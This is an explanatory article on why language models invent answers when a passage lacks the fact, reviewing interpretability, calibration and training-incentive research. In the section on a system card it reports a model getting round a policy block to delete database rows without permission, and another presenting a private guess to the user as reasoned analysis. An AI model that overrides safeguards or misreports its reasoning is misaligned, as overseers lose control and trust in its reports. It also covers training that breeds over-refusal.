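Detail can also affect which wrong answer a model gives. Suppose the answer-removed passage also included this sentence:

> The mayor laid the first stone on 4 June 1929.

The model's reply would then give a clue to how it had filled the gap.

| Reply | Possible route |
|---|---|
| 4 June 1929 | Copies the date of the first stone |
| 1931 | Adds a plausible building time to 1929 |
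| 4 June 1931 | Copies the day and month and estimates the year |
| 3 September 1931 | Estimates the year and invents the day and month |

Because one reply could be a coincidence, the tester can change the passage and ask again. If the new passage has the mayor laying the stone on 17 October 1909 and work beginning that year, a model that copies would give 17 October 1909, and one that estimates would give something like 1911. A model that still answered 1931 would be neither copying nor estimating from the passage.

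The evidence for copying is more direct. Wrong answers to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions often matched a phrase in the paragraph. In the study by Wang and colleagues, when a related statement was present, about 94% of the wrong answers repeated the value in that statement.

Repeating a value is sometimes reasonable. The minimum wage often stays the same for years, so the 1998 wage is a reasonable guess for 1997. The evidence of copying is stronger when the value has no bearing on the answer. One question asks for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, and the statement gives the population of a different Adams Township, in Coshocton County. On questions about entities with the same name, the models chose the statement's value 74% of the time, more often than on any other type of question. They may have copied the number or confused the two places, but they had no good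 reason to estimate one township's population from the other's.

Memory may also explain why these questions had the highest rate. Without context, the models answered about 30% of them correctly, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among the four specific options. They probably knew few of the answers and so had little to weigh against the number they were shown. For one group of questions about locations, they answered about 80% correctly without context, and chose the statement's value in only 8% of cases. Wang and colleagues caution that the groups also differ in sources and wording.

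Estimation depends on how far the details narrow the range of plausible answers. Suppose a model answers only if its best guess has at least a 30% chance of being right. With no context, every possible opening year for the footbridge is well below 30%, so the model abstains. If the context includes the fact that work began in 1929, the model might give 1931 a 40% chance and answer. It would then be wrong 60% of the time, although it has more information. The correct answers that Joren and colleagues recorded with insufficient context fit this account, because partial information can make a good guess possible.

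However, narrowing doesn't explain a complete date well. Even if 1931 has a 40% chance of being right, an average day in that year has only about a 0.1% chance. A model that followed the 30% rule would give the year but decline to give the day and month. The reply "3 September 1931" is far more specific than the details support.

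## What happens inside the model

Once a model has begun a sentence that needs a date, it picks the day, the month and the year one after another. It can therefore write "3 September 1931" without calculating how likely that whole date is.

### Why the invented answer is specific

When a reply to the passage with the answer removed begins "It opened in", almost every natural continuation is a year. The table shows made-up probabilities for the next token, with each year counted as a single token.

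| Next token | Answer-removed passage | Intact passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 1931 | 34% | 98% |
| 1932 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 1933 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Any other year | 14% | 0.3% |
| Something other than a year | 4% | 1% |

Without the sentence about the opening, the model assigns a 96% probability to the next token being a year, but no more than 34% to any single year. The reader sees only the one year that the software picks. If the software always picks the most probable token, the reply will be "It opened in 1931." If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the reply will name 1932 about one time in five.

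A full date hides even more uncertainty. Any single day has only about a 0.1% chance of being right, but a sentence that begins "It opened on" has to continue with one. As the model writes the date, the main alternatives at each step are other days, months and years, so uncertainty makes the answer vary from run to run without making it vaguer.

The model can still abstain after starting an answer. The 4% in the table includes continuations such as "It opened in a year that the passage does not give", and the next sentence could also correct the first. But an abstention usually begins with different words, such as "The passage does not", so the start of the reply reflects much of the decision to answer or abstain.

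### A default refusal

Researchers have traced this decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They studied features, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They mapped which features strengthened or weakened others, then changed some to see whether the reply changed.

One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognize the name and replied that it could not find a record of him. The main steps were:

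1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. This happens with almost any message from a user, so the default is to decline.
2. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates other features that favour naming a sport.
4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the ones that favour a sport.

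When the question is about Michael Jordan, the fourth step changes. Features for a known person and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The refusal depends on the chat format. When the model was given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without that format, it continued with "Pickleball". The model could already produce a specific guess, but the refusal features normally blocked it.

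They can also fail to block a guess. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name activated some of the features for a known person and a known answer, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

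A familiar name can turn off the default refusal even when the model can't recall the fact in question. The researchers also caused this misfire artificially by strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named seemingly random sports, including chess.

These experiments cover only a few prompts, and the researchers have mapped only part of the process. They had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

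### Recognition in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using many more names (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

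They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features, only a few of which are active at once. To find features for unknown entities, they calculated:

> separation = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that activate it

The features that best distinguished known from unknown entities did so for all four kinds of entity and appeared in the model's middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the leading "known" feature, while "20 Angry Men" activated the leading "unknown" one.

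The next step was to change these signals while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. In Gemma 2 2B:

- Strengthening the "unknown" signal led to almost 100% refusals. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.
- Removing that signal from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, although it did make the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

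The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The intervention was also strong, roughly twice the size of the internal state it changed, so a change this large may never occur in normal use.

Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly. If false familiarity alone caused models to invent answers, refusals should have fallen sharply. They could have fallen further, because removing the "unknown" signal produced a larger drop. The evidence is therefore stronger that a sense of unfamiliarity makes a model decline to answer than that a sense of familiarity makes it invent an answer.

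Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect on recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts associated with a name to the end of the question, where the reply begins. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the heads gave less weight to known names too.

### Whether a passage causes the same misfire

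None of these experiments put a passage in the prompt. The idea that surrounding detail turns off the default refusal in the same way is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here tests it directly.

The inference is plausible, though. No model has learned about the Calder Street footbridge in training, so its name alone should not suppress the default refusal. But a model can read the intact passage and answer "12 May 1931". If the same default applies when a passage is present, something in the passage must suppress it. That could be the date itself or the fact that the passage is about the right bridge.

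| Context | Refusal features if only the date suppresses them | Refusal features if the subject suppresses them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Active | Active |
| Passage on beekeeping | Active | Active |
| Answer-removed passage | Active | Suppressed |
| Intact passage | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The last column would show the Karpathy misfire, triggered by a passage instead of a famous name. This explanation fits the finding that models abstain more often when the passage is unrelated than when it is on the right subject, but many other mechanisms could produce that pattern. A direct test would measure the "can't answer" features in all four conditions, then strengthen them in the third condition to see whether the invented dates disappear.

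### Signals that a question has no answer

In other cases, the model may carry an internal signal that the answer is missing, but the signal may be too weak to stop it from inventing one.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an older Gemma chat model by comparing its correct answers with its wrong ones, leaving out refusals. One feature tended to be more active just before the wrong answers. In random pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, it was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to passages about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Such a feature is close to what a model needs for the footbridge test, except that the news report mentions the missing information and the answer-removed passage does not.

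Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signals of this kind in five reasoning models. They used mathematics problems, many from published competitions, that a program had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key figure. In the prompt, they told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information. On a test set of these problems, the models abstained between 17% and 54% of the time.

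Some failures resemble the invented footbridge date. In one problem about buying an appliance through a television advertisement, the model used a handling charge of $9.99 that was not in the problem and reached a definite answer. Because the problems came from published sources, the model may have remembered the charge instead of inventing it. In other failures, the model kept trying new approaches until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, so these were not confabulations.

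Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The models could then correctly abstain in more than half of the cases that had originally run to the token limit, and in a notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. The researchers then asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many gave a correct explanation. These explanations are weak evidence, because the researchers had already told the models that the problem couldn't be solved.

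They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. They drew on earlier work with probes, including a 2023 study by Slobodkin and colleagues. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. If half the test problems were solvable, a probe that accurate must have correctly classified at least 60% of the unsolvable ones. No model abstained on that many, so the internal numbers probably contained a signal that the problem was unsolvable in some cases where a model failed to abstain.

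However, the probe may partly have picked up traces in the wording left by the program that wrote the unsolvable versions. By the end of its reasoning, a model may also already have written that something is missing, which the probe could have detected. When the models failed, "I don't know" came up less often at the interruptions, and they gave it a lower probability when it did. This looks more like too weak a tendency to abstain than like reaching the right conclusion and then ignoring it.

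### "Fabrication awareness" in Claude Opus 5

The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, lists "fabrication awareness" among the main themes in an analysis of the model's internal state. According to the card, when the model invents facts, it internally represents them as fabrications.

The analysis used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal numbers at each token into a short description in ordinary words. A version of Claude read these descriptions alongside transcripts of the model's work and looked for mismatches between the two. Claude then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the result.

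The finding has several limits:

- The transcripts were ones that monitoring systems had already flagged as concerning, so they say nothing about how often the signal accompanies an invention in normal use.
- The internal numbers came from an earlier snapshot of the model, not the version that Anthropic released.
- One model wrote the descriptions and another interpreted them. Either could have made mistakes, and the investigator had instructions to look for hidden information.
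- Anthropic gives no example, count or rate for this theme, although it gives examples for some of the others.

It is also unclear whether any of the inventions filled a gap in a passage, because "invented facts" could equally mean false claims about work the model had not done.

Another theme in the same analysis is the opposite of fabrication awareness. In one transcript, a policy block stopped the model from deleting database rows, and the model used a workaround without asking permission. The descriptions of its internal state just before it acted suggested that it represented the user as having approved the deletion, although the user had not. If the descriptions are accurate, the model had invented the approval and represented it as true.

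The card also includes evidence that didn't require a decoder, from Anthropic's review of summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest concerning pattern was confident final answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. In one multiple-choice puzzle about a folded cube, the model wrote in its private reasoning, "without clearer net, I'll go with B". It then told the user that B followed from studying the diagonals on the faces. Most of these cases involved mathematics, but the reviewers also saw the model invent missing inputs instead of saying they were missing.

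### How context changes confidence

If the model gives its chosen year only a 34% chance, as in the made-up probabilities for the footbridge, software could flag the answer as a guess. Whether this works depends on how wrong or incomplete context affects the model's confidence.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) asked three models questions with no context, with correct context, and with context that another model had written to suggest a wrong answer. They collected 15 replies to each question under each condition. When correct context turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, the models' measured uncertainty fell. Uncertainty ideally should have risen when misleading context turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, but it did not. The models generally appeared more confident in their wrong answers than in their earlier right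 ones.

Part of that confidence may have been reasonable. When the prompt included context, it told the models to answer only from the sources and to say if the information was insufficient. A model that repeated the false answer was following its instructions, and it could be confident that the source gave that answer even though the answer was false.

The measure itself also leaves something out. Before a model's software calculates probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score. Zhou and colleagues calculated this kind of uncertainty from the K highest scores:

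> uncertainty = K ÷ (sum of the K highest scores + K)

This uncertainty measure depends on the total of the scores, not on how they are divided. With two candidate years, scores of 20 and 20, which make the years equally likely, give the same uncertainty (about 0.05) as scores of 30 and 10, which make one year almost certain. An invented footbridge date could therefore count as confident even if several years were equally likely. The comparison also used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each reply, which may not have included the answer.

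The study didn't test contexts with the answer removed. The closest thing is a single example in which the context told a model only to think about who had won the 2024 US presidential election, and the model replied that it didn't know. For the footbridge, the results suggest that a model could appear more confident in a date copied from elsewhere in the passage, such as the day the mayor laid the first stone, than in a date it estimated. A check based on confidence might then catch an estimate like "1931" but miss a copied date like "4 June 1929", though the study doesn't show whether this happens.

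### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could also ask the model directly whether the date came from the passage. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply to such a question. They gave four models a short document and a factual question, and after each answer they asked whether it had come from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). These are their four kinds of document, with the expected results:

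| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The models gave the expected answer and source in at least 92% of cases, except for one model that did so in only 81–82% of cases with irrelevant facts, mainly because it refused to answer. This qualifies the earlier claim that language models don't robustly track where their statements come from, since their reports about the source are usually right, at least in very simple cases.

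The models did not produce such a report by rereading the document to check whether it contained the answer. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues waited until the model had answered, then deleted the document from this cache or replaced it with another document. The reported source never changed, even though the models could quote the replacement when asked.

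The researchers then left the document unchanged and replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. This time the reported source changed in every case. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory could now report that "Paris" came from the document, even though its document was about snow. The report therefore depended on something the model had stored while answering.

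In two of the models, the researchers also changed these stored numbers in one consistent direction. A large enough change reversed the source the model reported at least 98.9% of the time without changing its answer. The same change, made while the model was still answering, could switch it between using the document and using its memory. Pushing the models towards memory changed 51% of one model's answers and 71% of the other's, even though the instructions were to use the document.

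The experiment used facts that the models knew, mostly with one-sentence documents, and never included an invented answer. An invented date for the footbridge would come from neither the passage nor reliable knowledge, but the question offered only those two options. The experiment also leaves open whether the stored information records which source the model used or only that the document contained the answer. In either case, a model that reports "context" for an invented date probably hasn't rechecked the passage, so a user can check the answer by asking the model to quote the sentence that gives the date.

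### Whether the model knows that it is inventing

Finding information inside a model that represents the answer as missing does not by itself show that the model "knows" it is making the answer up. Knowing usually means that the model can also use this information, for example to abstain or to say that it is guessing.

The cube puzzle provides the best argument for the second claim. In its reasoning, the model plainly described its answer as a guess, then presented it as the result of an analysis. It could have repeated that description to the user. If a model wrote "no opening date given, I'll say 1931" in its reasoning and then stated the year as fact in its reply, it would be fair to say that the model knew it was guessing. The interventions on Gemma add some support, because changing the "unknown" signal changed whether the model declined to answer. At least one signal of missing knowledge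 therefore affects behaviour, rather than merely being detectable by an outside program.

A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use when it writes its reply, so finding that information does not show that the model knows it is inventing an answer. A tree's rings record its age, but nobody would say that the tree knows how old it is. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the entity recognition they found does not imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts. The invented approval for deleting database rows suggests that some inventions come with no internal sign that they are false. A model's admission that it invented an answer would not settle whether it knew at the time, because its report about its source can change while its answer stays the same.

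To show that a model knows it is inventing the footbridge's opening date, researchers would need evidence from the same model and the same kind of passage. They would have to find a signal that the date is missing, show that the signal is present when the model invents a date, and show that strengthening it makes the model abstain. The signal should also affect the model's answer to a separate question, "Does the passage give the opening date?" So far, researchers have shown parts of this in different models on different tasks. These results show that a model can carry a signal that an answer is missing and still give one, but not that it always knows when it is inventing.

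## Why training favours a guess

A model may answer despite such a signal partly because of how developers train and test it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation. First, a model learns from its training text to produce false details about facts that the text rarely mentions. Second, later training doesn't fully correct this, because most tests give no points for "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

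### Facts that appear only once

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the collection, so models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays don't, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can't work it out from other people's. But it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on".

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

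A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but it would be bad at predicting text, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. Pretraining instead favours calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model must make some errors. They compare writing an answer with the simpler task of sorting answers into valid and wrong ones:

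> error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The sorter accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. Half of the answers it sorts are valid, and half are wrong ones picked at random. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often accepted answers appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

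Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the sorter accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364, and it rejects all of them. It is right about every wrong date but wrong about the true one, so its error rate is 50%. Because the sorter accepts nothing, δ is 0, and the formula gives the model an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

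Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model can't know. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that is mentioned nowhere else in it, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In the exact theorem, this bound is lower by a correction that shrinks as the sample grows, from about 12 percentage points for a million statements to about 1.5 for 100 million.

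This result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework is limited because it counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks.

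The newer version allows for prompts, so a prompt could include a passage. When the footbridge passage is intact, a model can learn the pattern of copying the opening date from the sentence about the opening. Without that sentence, the date is as arbitrary as an unknown birthday.

Confabulation is not inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid inventing anything by replying "I don't know" to everything else. Their proof covers only calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated.

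### What the score rewards

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and declining to answer earns 0, so guessing is better however small the chance. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and declining to answer is better.

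Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for an error. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects:

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above 0 only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when confidence is above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Average score for a guess with a 20% chance |
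|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.

The rule also helps explain why a model might invent a full date for the footbridge. "3 September 1931" has roughly a 0.1% chance of being right, so it earns an average of 0.001 points when errors carry no penalty, which is still more than an abstention earns. With a penalty of just 0.01 points for an error, the full date would no longer be worth guessing, although the year alone could still be.

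Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that abstaining might score lower than giving a fair answer with an invented detail. Adding a document search doesn't change the incentive. If the search misses the page about the bridge's opening, inventing a date still has a higher expected score than admitting that the date is missing.

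### From a test score to a habit

Benchmarks can influence training indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to compare versions of a model. In reinforcement learning, scores influence training directly. A program scores the model's replies, and the training software makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the program can check answers automatically, as in mathematics, developers often use the same right-or-wrong score as the benchmarks.

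*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes how this works in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to one question. Five are guesses, one of which is right, and three are abstentions. The table shows how far the score for each kind of reply is from the group's average.

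| | No penalty for errors | Errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| The right guess | +0.875 | +1.375 |
| Each wrong guess | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| Each abstention | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| All five guesses together | +0.375 | −1.125 |
| All three abstentions together | −0.375 | +1.125 |

Without a penalty, training on this question makes the model more likely to guess overall, even though four of its five guesses were wrong. Adding the penalty makes it more likely to abstain.

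If the question had no answer and abstentions earned nothing, all eight replies would score 0, so the software would not favour any of them. A model can therefore learn to guess from questions that have answers and keep guessing when an answer is missing.

### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the original paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of closed-book questions.

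| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini first. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was right in only 46% of the cases where it answered, so with a deduction of 1 point it would have scored −4 per 100 questions, and o4-mini −51. A model that always abstained would have scored 0.

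OpenAI reported these results about its own models in 2025. The models differ in more than how OpenAI rewarded abstention, so the comparison shows what an accuracy score leaves out but not what caused the difference. SimpleQA is also a closed-book test, so it is a weak guide to how either model would handle the footbridge passage.

### When almost every passage has the answer

Training on questions about passages can also give a model an incentive not to check whether the answer is there. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 questions, each with a passage, and 98 of the passages contain the answer.

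Suppose a model is given 98 answerable questions and two unanswerable ones. If it answers every question without checking whether the answer is available, it gets all 98 right and invents answers to the other two. If it checks first, it correctly abstains on the two unanswerable questions but also mistakenly abstains on three answerable ones.

| Scoring rule | Never check | Check first |
|---|---|---|
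| 1 point for a right answer | 98 | 95 |
| 1 point for a right answer or a correct abstention | 98 | 97 |
| 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error | 96 | 95 |
| 1 point for a right answer, −9 for an error | 80 | 95 |

Checking whether the passage contains the answer scores lower than never checking under the first three rules, even when a correct abstention earns as much as a right answer. A perfect check would score higher under the last three rules but only tie under the first. If half the passages lacked the answer, never checking would score 50 under the second rule, and checking, with its error rate unchanged, would score about 98.

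None of the studies discussed here reports how often the answer is missing in chatbot training data. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the share of unsolvable mathematics problems.

### The "hallucination tax"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In the standard training run, all the problems were meant to be solvable, and only a right answer earned a point.

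The researchers then tested the models on questions that had no answer. They made some of these by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur a key condition in a solvable problem. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The question gives neither the first number nor the total count, so it has no single answer. After standard training, a model assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. It invented the missing condition, as a model might invent the footbridge's opening date.

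All four models abstained less often after training. On 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. They counted a response as an abstention only if its final answer contained the exact words "I don't know", which misses abstentions phrased differently.

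They repeated the training with unsolvable versions of 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems, and gave a point for abstaining on those. Qwen2.5-7B's average abstention rate across the three unanswerable test sets stayed below 20% with a 1% share, but reached about 80% with 10% and 95% with 30%. A smaller model specialized in mathematics abstained only about 15% of the time with a 10% share, but about 90% with 30%.

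The result with a 1% share fits the passage illustration, in which unanswerable questions are so rare that rewarding abstention hardly affects the best strategy. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* tests models on a wider range of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair shared most of their earlier training, which makes the effect of the reasoning training easier to see.

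The reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, on questions they should have declined to answer. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects where reasoning training usually helps most. For some of these tests, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. This left less surrounding detail than the footbridge passage has, but the models often filled in the missing figures themselves.

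Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate but left its abstention the same or worse. Its written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models for which the developers released a copy after each training stage. These were the stages after pretraining:

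1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies.
2. Preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies.
3. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning. But for questions whose context lacked a key detail, the category closest to the footbridge test, it had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples may have included too few questions of this kind. If so, right-or-wrong scoring is only part of the problem, because a model can also learn to answer by imitating examples in which the answer is always available.

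### Evidence from newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models from six families. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the corresponding chat models. However, as the title indicates, a different reward can improve abstention, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily cause this loss.

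*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested current models on 6,069 robot instructions paired with images. On average, six models abstained on 41.3% of the instructions that referred to a missing object and 2.6% of those that were unclear about which object was meant. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. This comparison doesn't show the effect of training, because it varies only how much one model reasons. An absent object in an image may also be easier or harder to notice than an absent date in a passage.

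Reasoning training often reduces abstention, but it doesn't have to. In Mazur's tests with documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented answers less often with reasoning than without it. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on about half the SimpleQA questions.

### Objections to the scoring argument

A scoring rule with a threshold works only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% sure of an invented date has no reason to abstain under a penalty based on a 90% threshold. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. So the training that rewards guessing may also make a model's confidence less reliable.

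OpenAI replies that judging one's own knowledge can be easier than having the knowledge. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence. The internal signals that Liu and colleagues found in models working on unsolvable problems give this claim some support. Reinforcement learning also scores the answer, not the model's confidence in it, so it would penalise a wrong date even if the model was sure of it. Repeated penalties could therefore reduce overconfidence.

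User preferences may also encourage guessing. Someone who asks when the footbridge opened may prefer a date to being told that the passage doesn't give one, especially if they never find out that the date is wrong. If people or models rate replies this way, preference training would favour confabulation even if every benchmark penalized errors. Shi and colleagues suggest that the data for such training may also include too few abstentions or fail to reward them.

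The Tülu results don't support this as a general rule, because abstention mostly improved during preference training. But they come from one series of models whose developers chose the preference data, so they are weak evidence of which replies users of a commercial chatbot would reward. The scoring argument is compatible with both causes, but changing the benchmarks would remove only one.

A new scoring rule could also teach a model to abstain more often without teaching it to check the passage. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on grade-school mathematics and gave it a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". Before training, about 70% of its answers were right. When the reward for abstaining was sufficiently higher than the average reward for answering, the trained model answered no more than 20% of new problems. All the problems had answers, so most of these abstentions were over-refusals.

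The results of Shi and colleagues leave a similar doubt. After training on a set of problems of which 10% were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on solvable mathematics fell only slightly, so it had not stopped answering altogether. But the researchers did not report how often it abstained on answerable factual questions, so the 99% could reflect either an ability to recognise unanswerable questions or a general tendency to decline factual ones.

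Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question, so that a model could answer more readily at 50% than at 90%. Testers could then check whether its error rate changes as it should. This would identify a model that abstains equally often at every threshold, but a model could still adjust its overall caution without checking whether the passage contains the date.

Rewarding the right behaviour on matched passages would address this more directly. A developer could train a model on equal numbers of intact and answer-removed passages, giving a point for each right answer or correct abstention. A model that always answered or always abstained would then earn at most half the points. To do better, it would have to tell the two kinds of passage apart, ideally by checking for the date and not by noticing traces of the deletion. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026)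 also reward a model for identifying what is missing, which it could not do through general caution alone.

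## Instructions, checks and training that reduce confabulation

Anyone can change the instructions in a prompt, and a company that builds a product around a model can add software that checks its answers. Only someone who can change the model's parameters can train it on matched passages. Each of these measures can reduce confabulation but usually increases over-refusal.

### Telling the model not to invent

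The easiest measure is to tell the model not to make anything up. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested this on four models with very long texts. The researchers condensed Balzac's novels to various lengths, up to the most text each model accepts, and inserted made-up facts about the characters. Some questions asked for an inserted fact, some required an inference, and some tested whether the model recognized that information was absent.

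The standard prompt told the model to infer the most logical answer if the story did not state one. The other prompt added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither stated nor implied. It also prohibited assumptions and included the words "Don't make it up."

The table shows average percentages across all lengths. The fabrication rate is 100 minus the paper's faithfulness score.

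| Model | Fabrication, standard prompt | Fabrication, with instruction | Stated facts found, standard prompt | Stated facts found, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5 | 13.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9 | 10.2 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 99.4 | 98.7 |

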